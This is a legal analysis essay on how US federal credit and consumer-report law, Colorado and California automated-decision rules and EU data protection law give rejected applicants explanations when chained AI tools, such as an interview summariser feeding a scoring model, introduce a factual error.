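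On the most natural reading, the duty to give accurate reasons does not cover the upstream error. The reasons must describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and this notice does so. Under the commentary, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. These rules prohibit a lender from hiding or misdescribing its grounds but do not guarantee that the underlying facts are true.

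The purpose of the duty supports a broader reading. Congress added the right to reasons in 1976, and a Senate report on the change explained that if a lender had acted on wrong information, a statement of reasons would give the applicant a chance to correct it. A court could therefore find "length of employment" too vague because it hid the error the borrower needed to correct. Even so, the lender would probably only have to send a more specific notice. The duty to give reasons doesn't require the lender to check an AI tool's notes against the payslips.

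The borrower has a better argument if the upstream tool makes a judgement. Suppose the borrower does agency work and has had three employers in a year, which the tool labels "unstable employment", and the scoring model lowers the score because of that label. The lender has arguably considered the number of employers, since its own process turned that fact into the label. A notice that gave only "employment stability" would then leave out the actual ground. The Bureau used similar reasoning in its example about professions, where it objected to a broad heading that hid the real reason. Because the circular has been withdrawn, the borrower would have to base the argument on the regulation itself.

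The right to ask about outside information might also help. If another company ran the tool, the borrower could argue that the lender got the note from someone other than a reporting agency. The lender might reply that the information came from the borrower's own payslips and that the software only processed it. If the lender disclosed that the note listed four months of employment, the borrower would see the mistake immediately. Lenders could avoid the dispute by printing the value they used next to each reason, which Regulation B does not prohibit.

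### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The nurse has no general right to reasons under either Act. The most promising federal route is to show that an AI vendor's score is a consumer report. Two California job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to prove this in a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. According to AI CERTs, they sued in a California state court in January 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March.

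According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's software predicts whether applicants would suit a job and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" to them before a person reads the application. They argue that Eightfold compiled their data without the disclosures and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that their case depends on treating the resulting "Match Score" as a consumer report. According to *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*, the plaintiffs also rely on the pre-adverse-action step, arguing that employers break the law if they reject someone because of a consumer report without first giving that person a copy.

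To succeed, the plaintiffs must show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its score bears on personal characteristics or another subject in the Act's definition, and that employers use the score in hiring. Use in hiring looks easiest to prove, since both plaintiffs allege that Eightfold scored them for jobs and that employers then rejected them. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the argument about personal characteristics is stronger the more a tool makes judgements about a candidate rather than organising facts such as job titles and dates. Eightfold's alleged ratings of "hireability" and similarity to high-performing employees are judgements.

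It is harder to settle whether Eightfold is a reporting agency. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports that the plaintiffs allege the company scraped data on more than a billion workers. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the company's reply that it does "not scrape social media and the like". The company thus disputes where the data came from, but this does not fully answer the claim, because the Act covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it.

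Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* sets out two possible legal defences for Eightfold. Eightfold could argue that it does not assemble or evaluate information in order to supply consumer reports to others. It could also rely on an exemption for information that concerns only dealings between the person and the company making the report, though this would be difficult to apply if the score also used data from elsewhere.

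An earlier case gives Eightfold some support. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California considered a search tool that helped employers find a candidate's former colleagues. Its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) rejected the claim that the search results were consumer reports, partly because members had given LinkedIn their job histories to share them. Eightfold could make a similar point about the résumés applicants submit. The comparison is weaker for the score, since people who share a résumé have not necessarily agreed to let another company rate them.

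The plaintiffs also have less official support than they might have had. In Circular 2024-06, issued in 2024, the CFPB took the position that employers had to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act when they used third-party algorithmic scores about workers. It withdrew that circular with the others in 2025, but a court can still reach the same conclusion from the statute.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described the case on 1 October 2026 as still testing whether AI scoring tools fall under the Act. None of these accounts reports a ruling on that question. (*Mobley v. Workday*, another lawsuit over AI in hiring, concerns discrimination and not consumer reports.)

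A broad win for the plaintiffs would help the nurse considerably, because Vendor B's score of 58 resembles the Match Score. The employer would then have needed the nurse's permission to obtain Vendor B's score, and would have had to give the nurse a copy before sending the rejection. But if the copy contained only the number 58, the nurse still would not see the mistake.

But the nurse could ask Vendor B for the information in its file and the sources. Reporting agencies must disclose both, although they can withhold risk scores and similar predictions. If Vendor B had kept the summary, the nurse would find the words "lapsed in 2021" and learn that Vendor A had supplied them. The nurse could then dispute the entry.

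The plaintiffs' theory fits Vendor A less well, even though its tool made the mistake. The tool's summary organises facts from one interview and does not rate the nurse. The court could also decide for the plaintiffs on narrower grounds, such as Eightfold's alleged use of outside data. Such a ruling would do little for the nurse, because the chain used only what the nurse had told the employer.

If Eightfold wins because the court finds that such scores are not consumer reports, the employer in the nurse's case could argue that federal notice law did not require it to mention the score, the summary or either vendor. One trial court's ruling would not bind other courts, so another applicant could bring the same claim elsewhere. In the meantime, the nurse would have to look to state law, including Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions.

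## Colorado and California rules on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, Colorado employers that reject someone with the help of an AI system will have to explain what part the system played. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It exempts health-care providers from most of its duties, except when they hire staff, so a Colorado hospital that rejected the nurse would have to comply. California's new rules start on the same day and apply to fewer systems.

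Much of the detail in Colorado comes from rules that the Act requires the attorney general to adopt. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft to 11 August 2026. An interim draft followed on 6 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The text and numbering changed between versions. For example, the rule on naming data sources was 6.6 in August and 7.6 in October. Anyone relying on a draft provision should check it against the adopted rules.

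### When Colorado's Act applies

The Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and produces output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" the decision, which excludes clerical uses. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

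Vendor B's score easily meets this definition, because the employer's agent rejected the nurse for missing the cut-off. The definition is harder to apply when a recruiter sees a score along with other material. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two tests. Under the first, a score would fall outside the Act only if its effect on the outcome was trivial or incidental. Under the second, it could also fall outside if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

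Fisher Phillips predicted in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice would determine whether the Act covered some of the most common recruiting tools. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, preferred the second test and wanted it strengthened. The department chose the second test for its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

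Both tests came with a presumption that made it easier to show that a score mattered. In the August draft, the presumption applied if the score concerned the person, matched the outcome, and either reached the decision-maker or helped screen the data that the decision-maker received. The screening condition is important for chains because it covers an upstream system whose output the decision-maker never sees.

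The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, refers to output "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". If it no longer includes the part about screening, it will be harder to apply to upstream systems. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the recruiter, such as what else the recruiter looked at and whether they had the authority to disagree. In the nurse's case, nobody read the score, so the employer might argue that the presumption does not apply. That argument would not help the employer much, since the score alone decided the outcome.

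### The exclusion for summarising tools

Vendor A's tool made the mistake, but the Act may not cover that tool. The definition of ADMT excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". (The clause continues "of administrative processing", where "of" may be a typo for "or".) A second exclusion covers using ADMT to summarise information for human review, as long as the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

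Both exclusions depend on human review. Vendor A's summary went to Vendor B's model and no person read it, so on a plain reading neither exclusion applies. The summary also meets the main definition, because it is information that assisted a decision. It affected the outcome, since the nurse would have passed the cut-off without the error. Vendor A's tool should therefore count as covered ADMT.

The first exclusion concerns how someone uses the tool, so it should not matter if Vendor A replies that it sold the tool to help recruiters read interviews more quickly. Sending a recruiter a copy of the summary should not change the answer either, because the employer would still not be using the tool "solely" for human review.

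The exclusion is a bigger problem if a recruiter reads the summary and copies "licence lapsed" into a form, which Vendor B's model then scores. Because a person has reviewed the summary, Vendor A's tool may fall outside the Act. That review would give the nurse no more protection, because the recruiter had no reason to play the recording. The Colorado Department of Law repeated the first exclusion in its August notice without discussing summaries that another machine reads. Unless the adopted rules settle whether the exclusion covers such summaries, the attorney general or a court will have to decide.

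The presumption does not cover this kind of error. It applies to scores, classifications and similar outputs, and to any "other inference", which the August notice defined as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summary that called the nurse a weak candidate would be an inference. "Lapsed in 2021" is a false statement of fact, so someone would have to prove that it influenced the decision.

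### What an employer must disclose

Before using covered ADMT, an employer must give applicants clear notice of that use and tell them how to learn more. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough. The nurse might therefore have seen a general statement about automated tools on the employer's careers page.

The more useful disclosure is due within 30 days of an adverse decision. The employer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data used. It must also explain the rights to have wrong data corrected and to ask for human review.

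The Act does not expressly require the employer to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would add that duty. An employer would have to state its principal reasons specifically and accurately, as lenders already must under Regulation B. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score. If it relied on an inference about the applicant, it would have to identify the inference and the personal data behind it.

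The draft also addresses decisions that involve several systems. An employer would have to describe the role of any human reviewers and of "other ADMT or similar systems". The employer could therefore have to include Vendor A's summariser in the notice even if the exclusion applied, because a tool that is not legally ADMT could still be a similar system. Without that wording, the employer might have to mention only Vendor B's model.

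On request, the employer would also have to name each source of personal data. If data came from a third party, such as a data broker, the employer would have to name both the original source and any intermediary. Whether Vendor A counts as an intermediary is debatable. The nurse supplied the facts and Vendor A's tool rewrote them, so the employer might describe Vendor A as a processor of the employer's own interview data and list only the interview as a source.

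Under another provision of the August draft, an employer would be in breach if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision or how it used the person's data. This would prevent an employer from blaming an opaque model. But as with federal credit notices, an accurate explanation could still rest on an upstream error.

### What vendors must pass on

An employer needs enough information about a system to explain it. The Act requires developers to describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and training data to deployers, and to give them the information they reasonably need for their disclosures. But these duties apply only where someone marketed, configured, sold or contracted for the system to be used in this kind of decision.

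The maker of a component is also not a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge", even if the maker should have guessed. Suppose Vendor A sells its summariser as a note-taking aid and the employer connects it to Vendor B's model without telling anyone. Vendor A's tool may be covered ADMT because of how the employer uses it, but Vendor A owes the employer no documents.

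This rule gives vendors a reason not to ask what customers do with their products. An employer can largely solve the problem by describing the intended use in its contract with Vendor A, so that Vendor A knows about the use and has agreed to it.

If the documents never arrive, the applicant may also get less information, because the employer owes details of the system and its data sources only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the necessary information. This limit applies to the details available on request, not to the separate duty to describe the system's role. An employer could therefore omit a version number that Vendor B never supplied, but would still have to explain what role the score played.

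The August draft would also impose duties on midstream developers, companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own product and sell the result. They would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on to their customers. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models.

Vendor B is not a midstream developer in the nurse's chain, because the employer bought the two products separately. It would become one if it licensed Vendor A's summariser and sold it as part of a single hiring package. The employer would then receive Vendor A's documentation through Vendor B. That documentation describes the product in general, so the employer might learn that the summariser sometimes confuses dates or the status of licences, but not that it had done so in the nurse's interview.

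General-purpose chatbots raise a similar problem. The Act excludes a system that talks to consumers in ordinary language if its usage policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. A recruiter might paste an interview transcript into such a chatbot and ask for a summary. The employer could point to the chatbot's policy, but it would struggle to show that nobody intended this use, since its own recruiter did.

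In many chains, the vendors also run the systems. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the Act does not expressly address this, and asked whether vendors should have to help employers answer requests for personal data and for corrections. It also asked who should send the notice when a staffing agency runs the system and an employer relies on the result. The nurse would need a clear answer if the employer kept only the score and Vendor B kept the summary.

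Neither employers nor developers have to reveal trade secrets, though an employer must tell the applicant if it withholds something for this reason. Vendor B could probably keep secret the weight its model gives to a licence, but it would be hard to argue that a sentence about the nurse's own licence is a trade secret.

### The notice the nurse would receive

If the employer followed the August draft, the nurse's notice might read as follows.

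> We have decided not to offer you the post of staff nurse. We made this decision automatically, and no employee reviewed it. One automated system wrote a summary of your recorded interview, and another gave that summary 58 points out of 100. We reject every application that scores below 70. The main reason for your low score was your licence history. You can use this link to see the names, versions and developers of the systems, and the types and sources of data they used. You can also use it to request your personal data, correct factual errors or ask for a person to review the decision, where this is commercially reasonable.

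This is much more than the bare rejection the nurse would otherwise get. The table shows what it would and would not reveal.

| What the nurse needs to know | What the notice reveals |
|---|---|
| Whether AI systems made the decision | Yes, and that no person reviewed it |
| The score and the cut-off | Yes, 58 and 70 |
| Whether one system relied on another's text | Yes, if the adopted rules still require employers to describe similar systems |
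| Which companies supplied the systems | Through the link, though Vendor A could be missing if its tool is excluded |
| What lowered the score | Yes, but only as "licence history" |
| What the summary said about the licence | No |
| What the nurse said in the recording | No |
| What the score would have been without the error | No |

The phrase "licence history" would probably be specific enough, since the August draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as adequate reasons. The duty to identify the personal data behind a score probably doesn't require more, because the draft's examples mostly name kinds of data, such as rental history, without giving their content. A nurse with a valid licence would still have good reason to wonder how licence history could have lowered the score.

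The linked page could contain only general information about the systems, because the August draft would require it to appear immediately and without an identity check. To see the summary, the nurse would have to make a separate request for personal data, which the employer would have 45 days to answer. The draft defines this data to include scores and "all ADMT inputs pertaining to that individual", which covers the summary because Vendor B's model used it as an input.

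It is less certain that the employer must hand over the recording. Only Vendor A's tool used it as an input, so if that tool is not ADMT, the employer could argue that it does not have to. The exclusion for summarising tools could therefore determine whether the nurse can compare the recording with the summary. Without the recording, the nurse could still recognise the error from the summary and prove it with a copy of the licence.

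If the employer sent no notice, the nurse could not sue it under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw reports that the department, in a letter accompanying the October draft, said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so one missing or vague notice is unlikely to be a priority.

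### Business objections

The Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft are directly relevant to chains of AI systems. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even when a trained recruiter studies an application and independently agrees with the software, so the rule "penalizes accuracy". Employers would also have less reason to pay for careful human review if that review did not exempt them from the Act.

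The first point is fair, since agreement alone does not show that the software influenced anyone. But the October draft let employers rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only employers have. An applicant could hardly prove what a recruiter was thinking. The main burden on employers is keeping the records, which would be heaviest for those that process many applications.

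Crenshaw also objects to naming every data source. The October draft presumed that a deployer knew where its vendors got their information, including data brokers' own sources. The Chamber considers this impossible for companies with many suppliers, and warns of risks to security and trade secrets. It wants employers to disclose only categories of source, such as "public records" or "application data". Failing that, it wants them to name only the suppliers that gave them the data directly.

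The Chamber supports this with the Act's wording, arguing that a duty to disclose categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. This is unconvincing, because knowing who supplied data is different from knowing what kind of data it was. The practical objection is stronger, because an employer may be unable to make a distant data broker reveal its sources.

In the nurse's case, however, the term "application data" would completely hide Vendor A's role. The Chamber's fallback would be less harmful here because Vendor A supplied the summary directly to the employer's hiring process. In a longer chain, the fallback would cover only the nearest supplier, which might not be the source of the error.

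Two more of the Chamber's requests concern access to personal data. It wants employers to be able to disclose the categories of data behind a score without giving the score, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates. It also objects to a rule that, when someone else holds the data, would give the employer 15 days to list every third party that has it and explain how to exercise rights with each. The Chamber would limit the list to the direct supplier and allow 45 days. A full list would be very useful to someone in the nurse's position, who otherwise would not know which companies to ask.

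CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, focused on the Act's reach, calling Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and warning of conflicting requirements in different states. At the public hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Companies had about six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the Act's start date, which supports their complaint. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules.

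### The consumer groups' case

In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay instead asked the department to use the rules to close loopholes in the Act itself (EPIC, 2026). They argued that automated decision-making technologies often harm people from behind a corporate "black box", and that strong rules could protect Coloradans better.

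EPIC called the draft a positive step after the October hearing, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would allow companies "to continue to avoid responsibility". In a chain of AI systems, deployers could do this through the summarising exclusion and the actual-knowledge rule. Both are part of the Act, so the attorney general can clarify them but cannot rewrite them.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, addresses the nurse's difficulty more directly in *Making review rights usable*, a comment in Contestability. Thornhill argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong before they can raise a serious objection. A list of data categories does not let them do this. The nurse's draft notice supports the argument, since it names the right category but leaves out the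 false statement.

### California's higher threshold

California's rules come from regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's rules have no minimum size and also cover nonprofits, so a small clinic that hired the nurse could be covered in Colorado but exempt in California.

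California also regulates fewer systems. Its rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The nurse's rejection would meet California's threshold because no person took part. If a qualified recruiter studied the score and the application before agreeing to reject the nurse, California's rules would no longer apply. Colorado's might still apply, unless the recruiter's other information played a significantly larger role than the score.

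The human involvement test has a weakness when AI systems are chained. Suppose the recruiter checks Vendor B's score against Vendor A's summary, and both contain the same error. The employer could say that the recruiter analysed the output and other relevant information. A regulator could reasonably object that the summary is not independent information, though the three conditions, as Zweifel-Keegan sets them out, do not expressly require independence.

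California's definition is also hard to apply to Vendor A's tool alone. The tool's summary did not replace the employer's decision, which followed from Vendor B's score. An applicant would probably have to argue that the two tools formed a single system. Colorado's wording avoids this problem because it includes technology that merely assists a decision.

Where California's rules do apply, they require more information in advance than Colorado's. A business must explain which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output and what role any human plays. It must also describe the right to opt out and the alternative process for people who do. Colorado allows a short public notice before the decision and requires the details after an adverse one.

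After the decision, a Californian can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The nurse could learn the score of 58 this way, and an honest account of the processing might include the licence. But the nurse would have to ask, whereas a Colorado employer must send its explanation without being asked.

California generally requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception covers systems that a business uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the systems work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The employer could try to rely on this exception for Vendor B's model. The nurse could answer that a model scoring unchecked summaries does not work for that purpose, but would need evidence about more than one applicant's case.

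## The right to an explanation in Europe and the dispute over its value

In the European Union, people turned down by an automated system can ask the responsible company for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers argued for years about whether it entitles people to an explanation of a particular decision. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that it does, and the dispute is now about whether such explanations help the people who receive them.

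Article 15 works with Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the company must let the person respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. A company that only handles data on a controller's instructions is a processor.

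No person took part in the nurse's rejection, so it fits Article 22 well. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.

### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the GDPR guaranteed only a general account of how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. In the nurse's case, a general account would describe how Vendor B's model scores applicants, while the reasons would show why this applicant got 58.

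Their argument rested on the text of the GDPR, which mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the preamble and have no binding force of their own. Article 22 does not include explanation among the safeguards that companies must offer. Articles 13 and 14 require information about the "logic involved", but companies must provide it when they obtain the data. This is usually before any decision exists, so they can describe only the system in general. Wachter and her colleagues interpreted Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words.

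Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the people who receive it, and that they need it to use other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description would often not help them do that. The argument from timing is also weaker for Article 15, because people can ask for access after a decision as well as before it.

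### The court's answer in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the judgment, a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit.

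An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought it had. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she would need, including her data, the value the system gave each item, the formula, and a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the company's answers.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system worked and the result it produced. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so the recital's lack of binding force did not matter. It also reasoned from the purpose of the right, as Selbst and Powles had, because people cannot properly contest a decision without first understanding the reasons for it.

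A controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the system, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. The controller does not have to hand over an algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any gap between the good score it showed CK and the assessment it gave the operator.

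The employer could solve the nurse's problem with one sentence about different data, saying that the score would have been 81 with a current licence. But it might instead say, also truthfully, that several more years of experience would have brought the score above 70, and the nurse would then learn nothing about the licence. The judgment does not set out how a controller should choose which change to describe.

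Article 15 also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. The CJEU treated this right as the proper way to check whether the facts behind a decision are correct, and confirmed that personal data can include data the controller has generated. The nurse could therefore ask the employer for the recording and the summary as well as the score, and the employer would normally have a month to answer. Colorado's draft rules might let the employer withhold the recording, but in the EU it is the nurse's personal data whether or not Vendor A's tool counts as a decision-making system. The employer may still have to protect other people who speak on the recording.

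For a factual error like this one, the copy may be more useful than the explanation, but the nurse has to think to ask for both.

Companies can no longer refuse an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. They must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied this guidance and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*), more than five years after CK won her original ruling.

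### SCHUFA as a case about a chain

Only a company that has made an automated decision owes an explanation, and in a chain each company can say that another one decided. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), about fifteen months before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and supplies this score to banks and other firms. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

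The lawyer Beata Hubrig's commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026) describes how people used to be sent back and forth between the bank and SCHUFA. The bank referred them to SCHUFA, which replied that it supplied only a non-binding probability.

The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low, so the CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role.

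The reasoning applies directly to chains of AI systems. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not owe the person an explanation, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might owe one but could not give it, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this gap by placing the duty on the upstream company, which has the information.

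The ruling also means that a score can count as an automated decision in the EU even when a bank employee makes the final choice, provided that the bank relies on the score strongly enough. Under California's rules, by contrast, a decision falls outside the law if a qualified recruiter properly reviews the score.

### Whether the reasoning reaches an AI-written summary

Vendor B's score of 58 resembles SCHUFA's because it determines the result: the employer rejects everyone below 70. But SCHUFA is a controller, since it decides for itself what data to collect and how to use them. If Vendor B instead processes applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, the employer is the controller for the scoring and has to explain it, and Vendor B must help the employer answer. This would suit the nurse, who could send one request to the company named on the rejection. If Vendor B also used the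 data for its own purposes, it could be a controller for that use.

Vendor A's summary is a harder case, but there is a good argument that it is also a decision, because Vendor B's model reads nothing else and so depends on it completely. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly and refused to treat an influential earlier step as mere preparation. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so the processing need not involve a judgement about the person.

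However, the summary only restates what the nurse supposedly said. A credit score is already a judgement of whether someone is a good risk, and a low one nearly always led to refusal. "Lapsed in 2021" has that effect only after another system has interpreted it. Treating every influential summary as a decision would also do more than require an explanation. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so ordinary transcription and note-taking tools would become unlawful in many chains unless the employer could show that they were necessary for a contract or that the applicant had consented. A court would probably hesitate to go that far.

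The rejection itself may entitle the nurse to an explanation of the summary. It is plainly an automated decision, so the employer has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", which included the summary. An employer that described only Vendor B's model would omit the step in which its own process changed the nurse's data. This reading depends on the employer being responsible for both tools. If Vendor A were an independent controller that did not disclose its methods, the employer might know no more about them than the banks knew about SCHUFA's.

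### When three systems each contribute a part

The case before the CJEU involved a person, an agency and a bank, so the court did not have to decide what happens when several upstream systems share influence over a decision.

Suppose a lender buys three scores out of 100, for credit, fraud and income, each from a different company. It adds them up and refuses anyone with a total below 180. An applicant receives 65, 60 and 50, which makes 175. Five more points on any of the three would have led to a loan. Yet a low score from any one company does not lead to refusal in almost all cases, because high scores from the others can offset it. Each company could therefore argue that its score did not play a determining role.

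The lender's total is still an automated decision, so the applicant can ask the lender to explain it. The lender can explain that the income score of 50 lowered the total, but it may not know why that score was 50. The court tried to close this same gap in 2023.

A court could close this gap again by counting any score that would have changed the result, which would make all three companies answerable. Or it could hold the lender to the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining. A lender that buys scores would then have to buy the explanations too. It would be much easier for the applicant to write to one lender than to three companies, and the lender can put the necessary terms in its contracts. Neither judgment expressly requires this.

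AI systems may work in sequence, as when one tool transcribes a job interview, another summarises it and a third scores it. Each later tool depends almost entirely on the output of the one before. If such reliance were enough to make an output a decision, even the transcript would be one. It makes more sense to treat the whole sequence as the procedure behind one decision and to ask the employer to explain every step that altered the applicant's data.

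### The German ruling of October 2026

A person still has to show that the firm relied on the score, and the firm usually holds the evidence. German courts disagreed about how much proof to demand. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a firm had relied heavily on a score it paid for, unless someone showed otherwise. Several appeal courts demanded more proof.

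Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the question on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. The claimant had received a letter listing every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the previous year. For requests from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

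The court made the proof much easier for claimants, who need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a decision against them followed soon after. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. SCHUFA cannot do so merely by pointing out that banks have their own legal duty to check creditworthiness, since that duty does not show how much weight the score carried in practice. Hubrig says that this reverses the burden of proof. Pfitzer says, more carefully, that the burden stays with the claimant but the presumption helps to meet it.

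The court also said what a sufficient explanation would contain. SCHUFA's letter had rated each type of data on a scale from "++" down to a minus sign. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at those ratings, how it weighed the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as the widely differing scores. It would not have to give the formula or show that its model was scientifically sound.

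SCHUFA had argued that these explanations would reveal trade secrets. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the written judgments, reports that the court rejected this as a general defence. SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The appeal court in Dresden had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone, and must now rehear the cases. It may find that one figure, a "base score" that SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information, needs no explanation because no company received it.

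Hubrig regards this as a serious loss. People can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so a right meant to give them control only helps them limit the damage. The criticism is fair about weighting but weaker when the problem is a false fact, because the right to a copy of one's data does not depend on any decision. A nurse who suspected a mistake could ask for the summary before the employer had decided anything.

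The presumption could also help in longer chains, since the court based it on a general principle that EU rights must work in practice. The court also noted that, with three parties involved, none has all the information. But a claimant must know that a particular company sent something to the decision-maker. The nurse does not know that Vendor A exists, and Vendor A's summary went to another model before it affected the employer's decision.

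German law changed again after the ruling when section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv describes it in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. The technology association Bitkom (2026) complained that a February draft did not provide the legal certainty it was meant to, and objected to its ban on using address data. The earlier German law defined scoring as the use of a probability value about someone's future behaviour. If courts read the new provision the same way, it will not cover a written summary.

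### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) compares the GDPR with two newer EU laws that also provide for explanations. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers checks on whether a borrower can repay.

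| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects that uses the output of a listed high-risk system and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Any automated processing of personal data in a creditworthiness check |
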